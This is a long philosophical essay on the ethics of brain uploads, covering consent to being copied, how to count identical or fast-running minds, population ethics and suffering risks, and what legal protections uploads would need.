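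The keen worker therefore can't complain that its employer planted its love of accounts. But the children existed before anyone admitted them, whereas the employer created the keen worker because the worker's wishes were convenient. Bales objects to making service "the core of why you exist", and part of that objection still applies even if the worker's desires are its own.

Chomanski's charge of manipulation depends on how narrowly the employer selects. Hospitals and orchestras choose keen people, and few people would call this manipulation. A company that tested 50,000 saved states of Ana and ran only the one least likely to ask for a day off would control its workers' choices almost as thoroughly as a programmer could.

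The case for self-respect applies unchanged to uploads, because it concerns what someone is willing to do, not where the willingness came from. If a spur dies when it ends, a spur that gladly accepts this to finish the March invoices is like Sun Probe on a trivial mission. If ending is more like forgetting an afternoon, the spur gives up very little and can still respect itself.

Uploads would also need the freedom to change their minds. Petersen's laundry robot is free to quit, and Schwitzgebel and Garza want AI to be able to explore other values. An employer who resets the keen worker every morning to its state on the day it felt most enthusiastic prevents both. The worker could be sincerely glad to start work each morning, but only because it never runs long enough to begin considering other work. Its approval would be better evidence if it kept its memories and still approved after several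 years.

### Ten wrongs and what agreement could do about them

Bradley and Saad tell a story that shows how much an emulation might have to agree to. Around 2080, a company called OpenMind scans the brains of thousands of volunteers and combines them into one emulation, Emma. OpenMind then "aligns" her, shaping her goals until they match human values. It stages escapes to see what she will do, erases her memory when she chooses badly, and links unwelcome thoughts to stress or fear until she stops having them. Copies of Emma go through about ten billion subjective years of further tests before OpenMind releases her.

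Bradley and Saad identify ten ways in which OpenMind plausibly wrongs Emma. They don't claim that a typical emulation would suffer all ten, but they think a company would have to avoid or justify each. Emma is not an upload of any particular person. An upload of Ana would start with a working mind and ordinary human values, so it should need much less reshaping, but an employer might still want to watch, confine or deceive it.

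| Wrong | What OpenMind does to Emma | Could an upload's agreement remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | Makes her for its own purposes, knowing that it will harm her | Partly: Ana can agree to the use of her scan, but the copy cannot agree in advance |
| Destruction | Deletes whole copies of her | Perhaps, if the copy still agrees at the end |
| Suffering | Uses fear, betrayal and bereavement to train and test her | Yes, for hardship that it chooses and can stop |
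| Deception | Makes her think she has escaped | Only if it agrees beforehand to some deception |
| Brainwashing | Erases beliefs and goals that it dislikes | Perhaps by a free request beforehand, but not by approval afterwards |
| Surveillance | Secretly monitors her thoughts | Yes, if it knows and can refuse |
| Exploitation | Rents out her labour without paying her | Only if the terms are fair and it has other options |
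| Confinement | Keeps her in secure virtual worlds | Yes, for as long as it agrees |
| Stunting | Limits her abilities, including the power to revise her values | Yes for some skills, but not for the ability to reconsider |
| Disenfranchisement | Denies her a vote, property and contracts | No: it can choose not to vote, but not sign away all future say |

The last column goes beyond Bradley and Saad, who doubt that Emma's consent could do much to justify her treatment. OpenMind could not get her consent in time, because she would have to consent to the process that produces her consent. An upload of Ana has an advantage here, because Ana can discuss the plan with her family and a lawyer before anyone scans her. Her consent would not bind the copy, but the company would not have shaped the mind that gave it.

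OpenMind also needs to deceive Emma, and people can't give informed consent to something that others are hiding from them. Drug trials partly solve this problem by asking patients to agree that they may receive a placebo, without telling them which pill they got. An upload could similarly agree to spend some of its time in simulated tests. But if it had agreed only to false invoices, its consent would not cover a bereavement the company invented.

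Consent is the strongest justification for treatment that an upload can still refuse later, such as long hours or a monitor on its desk, and the weakest for treatment that damages its ability to refuse. If an employer deletes every doubt the keen worker has about its job, the worker's later approval shows only that the deletion succeeded. Bradley and Saad add that stronger evidence of consent is needed when the treatment mainly benefits someone else, as with donating a kidney to a stranger. Emma's mind also changes so much during training that her consent at one stage would not guarantee her consent at the next.

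Paying Emma would be better than not paying her, but it probably wouldn't make her work fair, because she could not easily spend the money or look for another employer. An upload that could do both would have a much weaker complaint about exploitation, even on a low wage.

If Emma's consent isn't valid, OpenMind might still defend its treatment of her by arguing that her life is good overall. Bradley and Saad reply with Schwitzgebel's example that having once supported a colleague's pay rise doesn't entitle him to punch her in the nose. A pleasant life for one copy also can't make up for what the company did to another. They also doubt that companies would provide pleasant lives, since most shoppers buy cheap meat rather than pay more for meat from animals that lived well.

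The company's remaining excuse is that if it treated emulations decently, it would fall behind and a crueller rival would take the market. Bradley and Saad accept that the ethics of such races are difficult, but they point out that if every company reasons like this, they help create the race. The leading company has a special duty not to start one.

Bradley and Saad also warn that Emma might suffer harms that no human can imagine, because her mind developed so strangely. Ana's upload would begin with a familiar mind, but nobody knows what a thousand years of doing accounts would do to it. Ana could agree to take that risk, as the first patients for a new operation do, but her lawyer could not tell her what she was risking.

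## How should a future of very many such lives be judged?

Consent concerns what people owe to a particular upload, not whether a world with a trillion uploads is better than a world with none. Hanson thinks the world with a trillion is better, as long as their lives are worth living. To check his judgement, one has to count the lives, estimate how good each one is and choose a way to add them up. Philosophers disagree about how to do each of these.

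### Do identical copies count twice?

Suppose a company starts two uploads of Ana from the same file and sends both the same invoices at the same moments, so the two programs go through exactly the same states. If processing the invoices causes a headache, there might be two headaches or only one.

Bostrom (2006) argues in *Quantity of experience* that two uploads running identically have two experiences, a view he calls Duplication. On the opposite view, Unification, there is only one experience. This question is separate from whether the two uploads are the same person, since one person might have two identical headaches at once.

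His main argument is moral. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain to the world. Torture would also cause no extra pain if an exact copy of the victim's brain state already existed somewhere else. Such a copy may well exist, because the universe may be infinite, and random processes in an infinite universe would almost certainly produce every possible brain state. Nobody could then cause any pain. A brain might even start producing experience one evening, when it entered a state that no other brain had ever been in, and stop two minutes later.

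Bostrom's other argument is that Unification would undermine scientific evidence. In an infinite universe, some astronomers will by chance measure the radiation left over from the Big Bang at 3.1 degrees above absolute zero instead of the correct 2.7. Astronomers here can trust their reading of 2.7 because far more observers get it than get the wrong one. Under Unification, each possible experience happens only once, however many brains have it, so correct readings would be no more common than mistakes.

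Bostrom found only one defender of Unification, the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. Zuboff imagined two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table. Surgeons swap their matter piece by piece until all of it has changed places. If you are one of these brains, you finish at the other end without ever moving there, so Zuboff concludes that you were at both ends all along. Bostrom replies that there is an experience at each end of the table throughout, whatever happens to the people.

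Yudkowsky (2008), in *For The People Who Are Still Alive*, is less sure how to count people. He asks whether an upload running in exact synchrony on three redundant processors is three people or one. Engineers use redundant processors to catch errors, so any carefully hosted upload might raise this question.

Bostrom imagines dividing a computer's copper wires lengthwise. Drawing an imaginary line down the middle of each wire changes nothing, but adding insulation along that line creates two computers, because each half could now carry on by itself if the other received different signals. By this test, three processors that could each run Ana's upload alone would produce three headaches. A machine that duplicated each tiny component and merged the results after every operation would produce only one headache, because a single operation is too simple to support an experience. Between these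 cases, part of an experience might exist twice. Bostrom also argues that unreliable components can produce a fractional number of experiences.

The dispute would matter less than it seems for most working uploads, because two copies of Ana that check different invoices will have different experiences within moments, and even Unification counts those separately. An employer could reduce the number of headaches only by giving every copy the same work at the same time, and would have no reason to pay for the duplicate work.

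### Does a faster mind have a larger claim?

An upload running at a thousand times human speed would live through about six weeks in one clock hour. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, think that subjective time is the right measure of how much someone gains from extra life. If the same is true of pain, one clock hour of pain would be about a thousand times as bad for this upload as for a human in equally intense pain.

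Mogensen (2023), in *Welfare and Felt Duration*, doubts this. He argues that if subjective time matters, it must be because of how the time feels, not how long people believe it lasted. A woman who is in pain for six minutes but thinks it was five is no better off for her mistake. He then examines two accounts of what it could mean for time to feel a certain way.

On one account, time feels slow when our thoughts speed up relative to events around us. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles per hour said the few seconds before the car stopped had seemed like five minutes. Mogensen accepts that fast thinking might explain such reports, but he sees no reason why faster thoughts alone should make a pain worse if its intensity is the same.

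On the other account, experience consists of separate frames, like a film, and time feels longer when there are more frames in each second. Some experiments on vision support the idea of frames. Mogensen replies that a mind without frames seems possible, and that its pains could still be longer or shorter. A higher frame rate may fill gaps during which we are briefly unconscious, so that more of each second hurts, but then the pain would be worse because it filled more clock time.

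The strongest intuition for the opposing view comes from simulations. Mogensen imagines tiny probes that record every neural event in the life of a woman called Simone. Engineers then run the recording as a simulation, sometimes in under an hour and sometimes over decades. Each run contains the same joys and pains in the same order, and nothing inside it reveals its speed. Many people conclude that each run contains the same amount of welfare.

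Mogensen thinks this begs the question. To say that two runs feel the same, we have to match the moments of one with the moments of the other. Matching them by clock time assumes that clock time matters, and matching them by how far Simone has got in her life assumes that it doesn't. Allowing any matching leads to an absurd result. Suppose a mind with almost no memory could feel a constant pain for either one second or two. Every moment of the longer pain would match some moment of the shorter one, so the two pains would count as indistinguishable, yet the longer one is surely worse.

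However, the two-second pain involves twice as much mental activity as the one-second pain, while every run of Simone's life involves the same amount. If the amount of activity is what counts, Simone's lives are equally good and a fast upload does have a larger claim per clock hour. This view would need a measure of activity that didn't depend on programming details, because calculating each second of a pain in twice as many steps would presumably not make it hurt twice as much.

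Measuring welfare by clock time also has strange consequences. A retired upload run at a thousandth of normal speed for $88 a year would gain as much from a year of contentment as a full-speed upload costing about $88,000, although it would experience less than nine subjective hours. Mogensen doesn't commit himself to clock time, and allows that neither measure may matter in itself. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists the choice between them as an open question. Subjective time still seems the better working measure for uploads, but that choice is uncertain enough to weaken any verdict that depends entirely on it.

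### More welfare from the same resources

Uploads might also have large claims because they could live on so little energy. Shulman and Bostrom give an example in which the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. At that rate, the energy for one year of human life would support 120 years of digital life. Even if a year of life gave an upload only 2% as much welfare as it gave a human, the uploads would get 2.4 times as much welfare from the same energy.

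Shulman and Bostrom describe nine ways digital minds could get more from resources than humans do. A faithful upload could be copied quickly, live cheaply and run at high speed, but most of the other ways would require a different kind of mind. For example, human pleasures fade with repetition, but designers could create a mind that never got bored. Evolution may also have made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal matters nearly as much. A designed mind could have pleasures as strong as the worst human pains.

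Other theories of welfare have the same implication. On a desire theory, a mind whose only desire was that at least fourteen stars exist would always have what it wanted. Some desire theorists would not count such an unreasonable desire, but designers could choose more reasonable ones that were easy to satisfy in a virtual world. On an objective-list theory, digital minds might have more knowledge and deeper friendships than any human could. Very large or very small minds might also produce more welfare per unit of hardware, since it would be a coincidence if human-sized minds were the most efficient.

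In Hanson's scenario, the market determines which of these possibilities uploads would actually enjoy. An employer has no reason to make a worker blissful unless doing so increases profits. A future full of subsistence uploads could therefore contain far less welfare than the same hardware might support.

A being can benefit more from resources without having higher moral status. A hospital with one dose of a drug might give it to a child who would gain sixty years rather than a man who would gain one. The child has the stronger claim to the drug, but the two have equal moral status, and an equal pain would count equally in either of them. Shulman and Bostrom call a being that is superhumanly good at turning resources into welfare a "super-beneficiary", and a being with superhuman moral status a "super-patient". Kagan's view allows for super-patients because he bases status on abilities that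 could exceed human levels. Other philosophers think nothing can rank above full moral status. A faithful upload of Ana would have only Ana's abilities, so neither view ranks it above her.

Super-beneficiaries could still be a disaster for humans. A simple utilitarian would have to give them everything and let humanity die out if humans were no longer useful. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which humans keep 0.01 percent of all resources. By the utilitarian's measure, this is about 99.99 percent as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. It might also be at least 90 percent as good for humans as keeping everything themselves, because digital minds would make the economy much larger. The compromise is attractive to anyone unsure which moral theory is right, though it would be hard to maintain.

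### One world with uploads and one without

World A contains 10 billion humans, who each live for 80 years at a welfare of 1 per year. World B contains the same humans, living the same lives, plus 1 trillion uploads. Each upload lives for 100 subjective years at a welfare of 0.02 per year, so its lifetime welfare is 2, compared with 80 for a human.

On the total view, the better world is the one with more total welfare. On the average view, it is the one with more welfare per life. A critical-level view counts only the welfare above some minimum, here 3 per life, and subtracts the shortfall of any life below it. The last column shows the results if the uploads' lives are slightly bad instead of slightly good.

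| Way of adding up | World A | World B | World B if uploads are at −0.02 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 800 billion | 2.8 trillion | −1.2 trillion |
| Average per life | 80 | About 2.8 | About −1.2 |
| Sum with a critical level of 3 per life | 770 billion | −230 billion | About −4.2 trillion |

On the total view, World B is more than three times as good as World A. This supports Hanson, although he would probably consider 0.02 too low, since he expects uploads to live about as well as humans. The methods disagree because the uploads' lives are barely worth living. If those lives were worth 1 a year, as the humans' are, all three methods would favour World B.

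The average view fits the common feeling that life should not get worse on average. But it implies that World B is much worse than World A, even though no human has lost anything and every upload is glad to be alive. It also implies that adding miserable lives can make a world better. If everyone had a life worth −10, adding people with lives worth −5 would raise the average.

Yudkowsky has a similar preference for quality, but for a different reason. If the universe is large enough, he argues, everyone who could exist does exist somewhere, so creating a person here doesn't save her from never being born. He concludes that it is better to make sure that the people in one's own region live well, though he admits that he is confused about this. One of his readers objected that if all that matters about a mind is that it exists somewhere, nothing anyone does can make a difference. Bostrom also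 reasons from an infinite universe but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that each additional copy counts.

The critical-level view gives no reason to fill the world with lives barely worth living, but it also implies that adding a mildly good life makes the world worse. Adding the trillion uploads lowers the total by 1 trillion, while adding 100 billion people with miserable lives, each worth −2, would lower it by only 500 billion. The view therefore implies that adding the miserable people would be better than adding the uploads, which the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius named the "sadistic conclusion".

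Spurs cause more trouble for both views, because both views depend on where one life ends and another begins. If an upload does its hundred years of work as 36,500 spurs that last a day each, their welfare still adds up to 2, and the total view gives the same answer however one divides the lives. But if each spur counts as a separate life, the critical-level view subtracts 3 for each, or 109,500 altogether. Even a century lived at the humans' level of 1 a year would add only 100. Someone who holds the critical-level view could treat all the spurs as branches of one life, or set the minimum per year instead of per life.

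Another group of views gives little or no weight to creating happy people. Shulman and Bostrom quote the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people." On a strict version of this view, the uploads' happiness is no reason to create World B. That version also implies that nobody has a moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of people not yet born, so most people would reject it. A weaker version gives extra weight to people who already exist. Once the uploads are running, they are existing people too, so their welfare counts even on the strict version.

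### From adding lives to replacing them

World B is easier to accept than Parfit's repugnant conclusion, because nobody in World B has to give anything up. The repugnant conclusion, which made the total view notorious, is that for any population of very happy people, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. For example, a world that contained only the trillion uploads would have a total of 2 trillion, so on the total view it would be better than World A even though the humans were gone.

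Someone who thinks World B is better than World A may find it hard to reject a third world with much lower welfare per person. If the welfare in World B were shared out so that all 1.01 trillion humans and uploads had lives worth 3, the total would rise to 3.03 trillion, the worst off would gain, and everyone would be equal, so this seems to be an improvement. But if this equal world is better than World B, and World B is better than World A, then the equal world is also better than World A, even though each life in it is worth less than 4 percent of an ordinary human life in World A. Sharing welfare this way would mean taxing humans to support uploads, which Shulman and Bostrom expect a simple utilitarian to demand.

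Critics of the total view usually treat the repugnant conclusion as proof that the view is wrong. However, the encyclopedia article *Nonidentity problem* notes that some philosophers think almost all credible theories of population ethics imply some form of it. If they are right, it can't be a decisive objection specifically to Hanson's judgement. It is still a good reason not to exchange a world of flourishing people for a larger total of wellbeing without much more confidence in the total view.

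Replacing biological humans with uploads is also risky because the uploads might not be conscious. According to Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, biological humans could lose their income to uploads and die out, and if the uploads were unconscious, the feelings that make life worth living might disappear with us. A world of only uploads has a total of 2 trillion if they are conscious and zero if they are not. Someone who cared only about the expected total would prefer it to World A if the chance of consciousness were above 40 percent. At 41 percent, that person would be accepting a 59 percent chance that nobody would feel anything.

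### Lives close to zero

The total for World B also depends heavily on small differences in each upload's welfare. Changing it from 0.02 to −0.02 a year reduces the total by 4 trillion, five times all the welfare in World A. Slightly longer work shifts, or a little more worry about deletion, might be enough to cause that change. The Global Priorities Institute asks whether anyone can reliably tell which lives fall above zero and which below. This would be especially difficult for uploads, because employers may have copied them for their willingness to go on living, whether or not they were happy.

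Errors about how happy individual humans are partly cancel out in a large population, since some people are happier than we think and others are less happy. Errors about uploads may not cancel out if most of the trillion uploads were copied from a few thousand people and did similar work. If we misjudged the happiness of an accountant who was copied a billion times, we could make the same error about every copy.

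The comparison also depends on whether lives are measured in subjective time or clock time. If World B's uploads ran at a thousand times human speed, each would finish its hundred subjective years in about five weeks. Measured by clock time, each upload's life would be worth 0.002, and all the uploads together would add only 2 billion to the humans' 800 billion. Anyone who judges World B to be hugely better is therefore assuming that Mogensen is wrong to doubt the importance of subjective time.

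Even if the total view is right and the uploads' lives are good, subsistence wages may not produce the largest total. Suppose that paying uploads 10 percent more than their running costs would raise their welfare from 0.02 to 0.05 a year, by giving them savings and an occasional free afternoon. If employers spent the same amount, they could hire about 909 billion uploads instead of 1 trillion, and the uploads' combined welfare would rise from 2 trillion to about 4.5 trillion. When lives are barely worth living, a small improvement can easily outweigh a small reduction in numbers. Hanson told Hughes that high wages would prevent many uploads from existing, but that alone does not show that low wages would produce more total welfare.

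### Suffering on a vast scale

The prospect of so many lives worries people who care more about preventing misery than about creating happiness. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) define a suffering risk, or s-risk, as the risk of severe suffering that vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far. They note that a civilization could survive in conditions worse than extinction, just as some fates seem worse than death for an individual.

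They distinguish three kinds of bad outcome. In an astronomical suffering outcome, only a fraction of the population may suffer terribly, but the population is so large that their suffering exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history. In a net suffering outcome, at some time more people have mostly unhappy lives than mostly happy ones. In a pan-generational net suffering outcome, the same is true when one counts everyone who will ever live.

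World B with its uploads at −0.02 is a net suffering outcome, even though nobody in it is in agony. Another version could contain agony without being a net suffering outcome. If 1 percent of the uploads lived at −1 a year, as far below zero as the humans are above it, 10 billion beings would each suffer for a century. The total would still be 1.78 trillion, more than twice that of World A, so this version would be better than World A on the total view.

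Sotala and Gloor consider much larger populations. They cite an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If one in a billion of those minds lived in hellish conditions, there would be 10¹⁶ victims, ten thousand times the number of uploads in World B.

Classical utilitarians might accept such suffering if it were unavoidable and outweighed by happiness. Other people think that no amount of mild contentment can make up for torture. Prioritarians, who give more weight to helping those who are worse off, would usually rescue the victims before creating more happy uploads. Some Buddhists and followers of Epicurus regard happiness as the absence of suffering, and on that view the majority's contentment would not offset any of the suffering. Sotala and Gloor conclude that almost every plausible theory gives some reason to prevent s-risks, but that theories differ on whether to accept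 a higher risk of extinction to do so. They recommend looking for measures that reduce one danger without increasing the other.

Whether competition is likely to cause severe suffering depends on the work. Employers may gain little from terrifying uploads who do skilled jobs, so the greater danger may come from owners who want something other than good work. The cheap hardware that could support so many happy lives would also make miserable ones cheap to run. Preventing that misery would require very little sacrifice from happy uploads and humans, so Shulman and Bostrom include it in any policy that people with different values could agree on.

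### The slave child

Totals and averages leave out the individual upload's complaint. In 1982 the philosopher Gregory Kavka described a couple in a society that permits slavery. They don't plan to have children, but a slaveholder offers them $50,000 to have a child who will be his slave, and they accept because they want to buy a yacht. Suppose the child's life is hard but worth living. The parents seem to have done something terrible, but the child can't say that they should have given him a better life, because without the contract he would not have existed.

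This is a version of the non-identity problem, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, arises whenever a choice affects who comes into existence. If a couple conceive at a different time, they will probably have a different child. A climate policy will also affect who meets whom and when they have children, so few people in the distant future will be able to say that a bad policy left them worse off.

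An employer could use this reasoning to defend a subsistence wage. If it had to treat copies of Ana better, it would make fewer of them, so the keen worker might never have run. As long as that worker's life is worth living, the employer has apparently benefited the worker by creating it.

The defence covers only the decision to create someone. Once the slave child is born, his owner can free him, and he will still be the same child. Similarly, the employer could give the keen worker a day off tomorrow, and it would still be the same worker. The employer can't defend everything it does to the worker by pointing out that it created the worker.

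Even as a defence of creation, the argument works less well for uploads than for children. Delaying conception usually leads to a different child, but a company can store a file for a year without changing it. If the company would have started the same copy even if it had to give it a month's savings, the copy can fairly complain that it has none. The argument applies only to copies that the company would not have made on better terms. In the earlier wage example, a $20 minimum would have halved the number of copies, but if they all started out identical, nobody could say which half would not have existed.

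The planless worker is a harder case because it is unclear whether running Ana's file unedited would have given this worker a better life or created someone else. If the edit was small, the company seems to have damaged the person it was about to start, but if little of Ana was left, the worker looks more like the slave child.

Kavka's own answer was to extend Kant's rule against using people merely as a means so that it also forbids creating them merely as a means. Under this rule, the parents who wanted a yacht acted wrongly, and so would a company that ran copies of Ana only for their output. The rule gives less reason to object to a company that also cared how the copies' lives went. Another answer, raised as a question in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that our duties may go beyond making things better for particular people. The parents would then have done wrong by adding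 a slave to the world, even if they left nobody worse off.

### Creating someone at another's mercy

An upload could be at the mercy of whoever ran its hardware even if the law forbade slavery. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, asks whether this makes it wrong to create one. He starts from Nicholas Vrousalis's definition, under which one person is vulnerable to another if he lacks something he needs to flourish and can get it only from her, and she is free to withhold it. He is less vulnerable if others can also supply it, or if rules limit her freedom to refuse.

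By this definition, an upload with a single host would be extremely vulnerable. Small children are in a similar position, but they grow out of it, whereas an upload with an adult mind might remain so for its whole existence. Adults sometimes choose to trust other people with their lives, for example by boarding a plane, but an upload can't choose whether to be created.

Chomanski tests his intuitions with a story about a man called Balthasar. A genie offers to turn a frozen embryo, which would otherwise never develop, into a child with a good chance of a decent life, but the child will always carry an implant that only Balthasar controls. He could use it to change the child's mood, intelligence or personality, or to kill the child instantly. Chomanski thinks it is permissible for Balthasar to accept the offer if everyone always acts justly, but wrong if people are selfish and enjoy cruelty,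 because somebody will almost certainly abuse the child.

The embryo, like the slave child, has no other chance of life. Chomanski still thinks the likelihood of abuse is enough to make creating the child wrong, without asking whether its life would be worth living on balance. That test seems better for uploads than waiting for each copy to report whether it is glad to exist.

Most real people are neither perfectly good nor sadistic, so Chomanski thinks the answer depends on institutions. The number of uploads makes this more urgent. If a trillion uploads each had their own host and one host in 10,000 was abusive, there would be 100 million victims. Licences and inspections might help, but the officials would be as fallible as everyone else. Chomanski notes that several studies found no effect of child protection investigations on children's wellbeing. He is more hopeful about competition,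 in which uploads would pay rival agencies to protect them and leave any agency that served them badly.

His proposal assumes that uploads have money to spend, but a subsistence wage would leave them none. A large family of copies might get protection more cheaply by sharing one contract, but its members would still need to earn somewhat more than subsistence. Leaving would also be harder for an upload than for a human customer. If an upload moved to a kinder host but the old host kept its file, the old host could start another copy, which would remember deciding to leave but would still be on the old host.

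## What protections would uploads need, and could they last under competition?

An upload that moved to a kinder host would still need a law against running the copy it left behind, and an inspector who could detect violations. Existing rights would offer only limited protection, because lawmakers wrote them for people who cannot be copied, paused or sped up.

### Where human rights stop working

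Suppose a town of 10,000 voters gives every running upload a vote. A developer who wants a new shopping centre could start 10,001 copies of an enthusiastic supporter, run them for an hour on polling day at $10 each, and win for about $100,000. Every copy would sincerely want the shopping centre, so he would not have bribed anyone. If the town required a year's residence, idle copies would cost him nearly $900 million, but copies that worked for a subsistence wage would cover their own running costs. A large employer of uploads could therefore get a bloc of voters at no net cost. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once people can mass-produce minds loyal to a cause, a society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the making of such minds.

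A basic income has a similar weakness. Suppose a country spends $1 trillion a year to give 100 million humans $10,000 each. If 10 billion uploads claimed equal shares, everyone would get about $99 a year. No human could live on that, although an upload could barely afford to run at a thousandth of normal speed. Shulman and Bostrom point out that giving the money to whoever would benefit most wouldn't help the humans either, because the sum that keeps a human alive for a day might keep a digital mind running for a year.

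A right to life would forbid an employer from deleting an uploaded worker, but perhaps not from pausing one for a century. The employer could say that it had killed nobody because it still had the file, even though the worker gets no more life until someone runs the file. A law for uploads would have to limit how long anyone may pause them against their will.

Rules that count hours and days also fail when uploads run faster or slower than humans. An eight-hour limit on the working day would let an employer run an upload at a thousand times human speed for 8,000 subjective hours, or about eleven months, without a break. Thirty days' notice of eviction would give the same upload 82 subjective years to find a new host, but an upload retired at a thousandth of human speed would have 43 subjective minutes. Lawmakers could measure the working day in subjective time, but if they did the same for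 the notice period, the retired upload's host would have to wait 82 calendar years to evict it.

Rights that sound reasonable separately can also conflict. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* proposes seven rights for human emulations, including the rights to refuse shutdown and to copy oneself. An upload with both rights could make a million copies that it couldn't afford to run and oblige somebody else to keep them running.

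### One vote for each original

One way to fix elections is to count originals instead of copies. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who copy themselves might have to share their vote with the copies. *3. Uploading*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, similarly proposes one vote for each person who once had a body. If Ana ran 999 copies, she and each of the copies would have a thousandth of a vote.

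To judge whether treating uploads differently from humans violates the principle that a mind's material doesn't affect its moral status, Shulman and Bostrom ask whether we would accept the same rule for humans with the same powers. If people could pour garden waste into a reactor and get a baby every few minutes, most societies would limit how often they did. If humans could duplicate themselves, constitutions would presumably stop people from winning elections by paying for the most duplicates. A restriction that passes this test is based on the ability to copy, so it would apply equally to a human who could copy herself.

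However, *3. Uploading* also divides human rights and moral worth among the copies, which is much harder to defend than dividing votes. A vote is a share in a collective decision, so it makes sense to divide it, but a headache is just as bad when 999 other people have headaches too. If copies have separate experiences, each has its own interest in avoiding pain, regardless of how the law counts their votes.

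Sharing votes would also leave uploads with very little power. If a trillion uploads came from 5,000 people, they would have 5,000 votes between them, against billions for humans. *A world of competing human emulations* doubts that governments would keep defending uploads on private servers, because democracies are stable partly because the public could rise up, and these uploads couldn't. *3. Uploading* is more optimistic, because angry people who know how to sabotage a high-tech society would be a serious danger to it. A reader replied that the owners could turn the troublemakers off. Someone who stole Ana's file could also dilute her vote by making illegal copies, unless the law gave those copies no part of it. Bostrom and Shulman allow for limits on the political power of such copies, even though the copies would have the same moral status as Ana.

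### Paying for a copy before making it

Copying need not bankrupt a welfare system if people pay for their copies in advance. Shulman and Bostrom suggest requiring a bond large enough to meet the new mind's needs, or issuing a limited number of permits. Permits would limit the number of copies without making them any less poor, while a bond would also give each copy something to live on, provided the copy could draw on the money.

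The cost depends on what kind of life the bond guarantees. At $10 an hour, running a copy at human speed costs $87,600 a year, and covering that forever would take an endowment of about $2.9 million at 3 percent interest. Only a few rich people would make copies at that price, and almost all the lives that Hanson hopes for would never begin. Retirement at a thousandth of human speed costs $88 a year, which would take an endowment of only about $2,900. For a copy that works for decades, the lost interest on that sum would add about a cent an hour to its running cost.

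This smaller bond would be cheap protection for long-lived workers but would make spurs almost unaffordable. A spur that works for five hours costs $50 to run, and a $2,900 endowment would make it about sixty times as expensive. Lawmakers who accept that a spur's end is like forgetting an afternoon might exempt spurs from the rule. Employers would then have a strong reason to replace long-lived workers with spurs, so exempt work could become the norm.

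Even a generous endowment could fail if electricity became more expensive or interest rates fell. It would be safer for an independent trustee to control the fund, since an employer could threaten to withhold the money.

### Storage and speed

Bostrom and Shulman recommend that companies store the final states of today's most advanced AI systems, in case someone can later revive them and improve their lives. They think it might be reasonable to spend about 0.1 percent of a system's running budget on this. For an upload on hardware that costs $10 an hour, that would be about a cent an hour. Mandatory storage would turn most deletions into pauses and give uploads whose jobs had disappeared a chance to run again.

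A right to run again would be more expensive, because somebody would have to pay for the hardware. Suppose a government charged every working upload 1 percent of its running cost, or $876 a year. That would be enough to run ten retired uploads at a thousandth of normal speed. If employers replaced each worker once a year, the levy would cover all the retired uploads for only about ten years. The government could then raise the levy, wake the retired uploads in turn or hope that hardware got cheaper.

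Storage could also harm the upload it was meant to protect. A torturer who had to keep his victim's file could run it again, and a badly damaged upload might not want to be run again at all. In the talk that Gizmodo reports, Sandberg asks whether people should end or indefinitely store emulations that have rights but cannot express their wishes and have lives not worth living. An upload could leave instructions while it was well, as patients do, and an outside trustee could keep the file away from the host.

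Sandberg also raises the possibility of "time-rate rights", which would entitle an upload to run at human speed so that it could take part in ordinary society. Without them, an employer could keep a worker out of court without pausing it, by slowing it to a thousandth of normal speed so that a day-long hearing lasted less than a minute and a half of the worker's time. But a constant right to human speed would raise the cost of retirement from $88 to $87,600 a year, and so eliminate the cheapest alternative to deletion. A right to one hour a week at human speed would cost about $520 a year. That might be enough time to vote, see a doctor or talk to a lawyer, although the upload's human friends would still seem to age very quickly.

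### Threats and stolen copies

A law against threatening uploads with pain or deletion would protect them even if their employers never carried out the threats. But violations would be hard to prosecute, because an employer could restore the upload from a backup made before the threat, leaving it with no memory of what happened. Inspectors would need records that the employer couldn't alter. The ban would also do little for an upload in debt, because its employer could pressure it without mentioning deletion.

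Bostrom and Shulman think pirating a digital mind can amount to kidnapping and human trafficking. A thief might copy an upload's file without the upload noticing, since the original would keep running. Sandberg proposes that uploads have strict privacy and legal protection for the hardware they run on, or own it outright, because it is in a sense their body. Encryption and tamper-resistant machines might help. Chomanski's worry about fallible officials applies here too, but we already rely on imperfect police to protect us from burglars. The usual remedy is to have others check on the police.

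Protecting uploads would depend heavily on whether computers can be made secure. An upload could legally own its hardware and still lose control of its mind if the machine were poorly defended. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that publishing the methods and code of brain emulation would probably make it safer if the computers could be kept secure, but might make it more dangerous if serious insecurity is unavoidable. They tentatively favour openness.

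To find uploads being abused in secret, inspectors would have to search private computers, which might also hold personal files. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a digital inspector that searches everything, reports whether it found a crime and then erases whatever else it learned. If its code were public, owners could check that it would not leak their secrets. But if the inspector were itself conscious, protecting uploads would depend on regularly erasing a conscious mind's memories.

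Chomanski suggests letting other people sue on behalf of emulated animals that cannot complain, and keep part of the damages. This could also help an upload that could not reach a court. But it would reward someone for arranging abuse and then suing over it, so he suggests that creators' insurers might guard against that.

### When many copies are one legal person

A participant in the reading group *Superintelligence 18* proposed treating a family of copies as a single "citizen unit". The unit would receive a fixed number of votes and one basic income, whatever its size, and would organise itself as it liked. If it made too many copies, the family itself would lose out, so the proposal deals with both the shopping-centre election and the basic income.

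But the participant would also let a family that had budgeted badly kill some of its members, or perhaps merge their memories into another copy. Another reader asked how a law that allowed killing inside a family could prevent abuse there. He imagined someone who, before copying himself, arranges for one copy to suffer and the other to benefit. The arrangement is worthless if the suffering copy can complain to a court, but if it can't, the family's independence protects its abusers.

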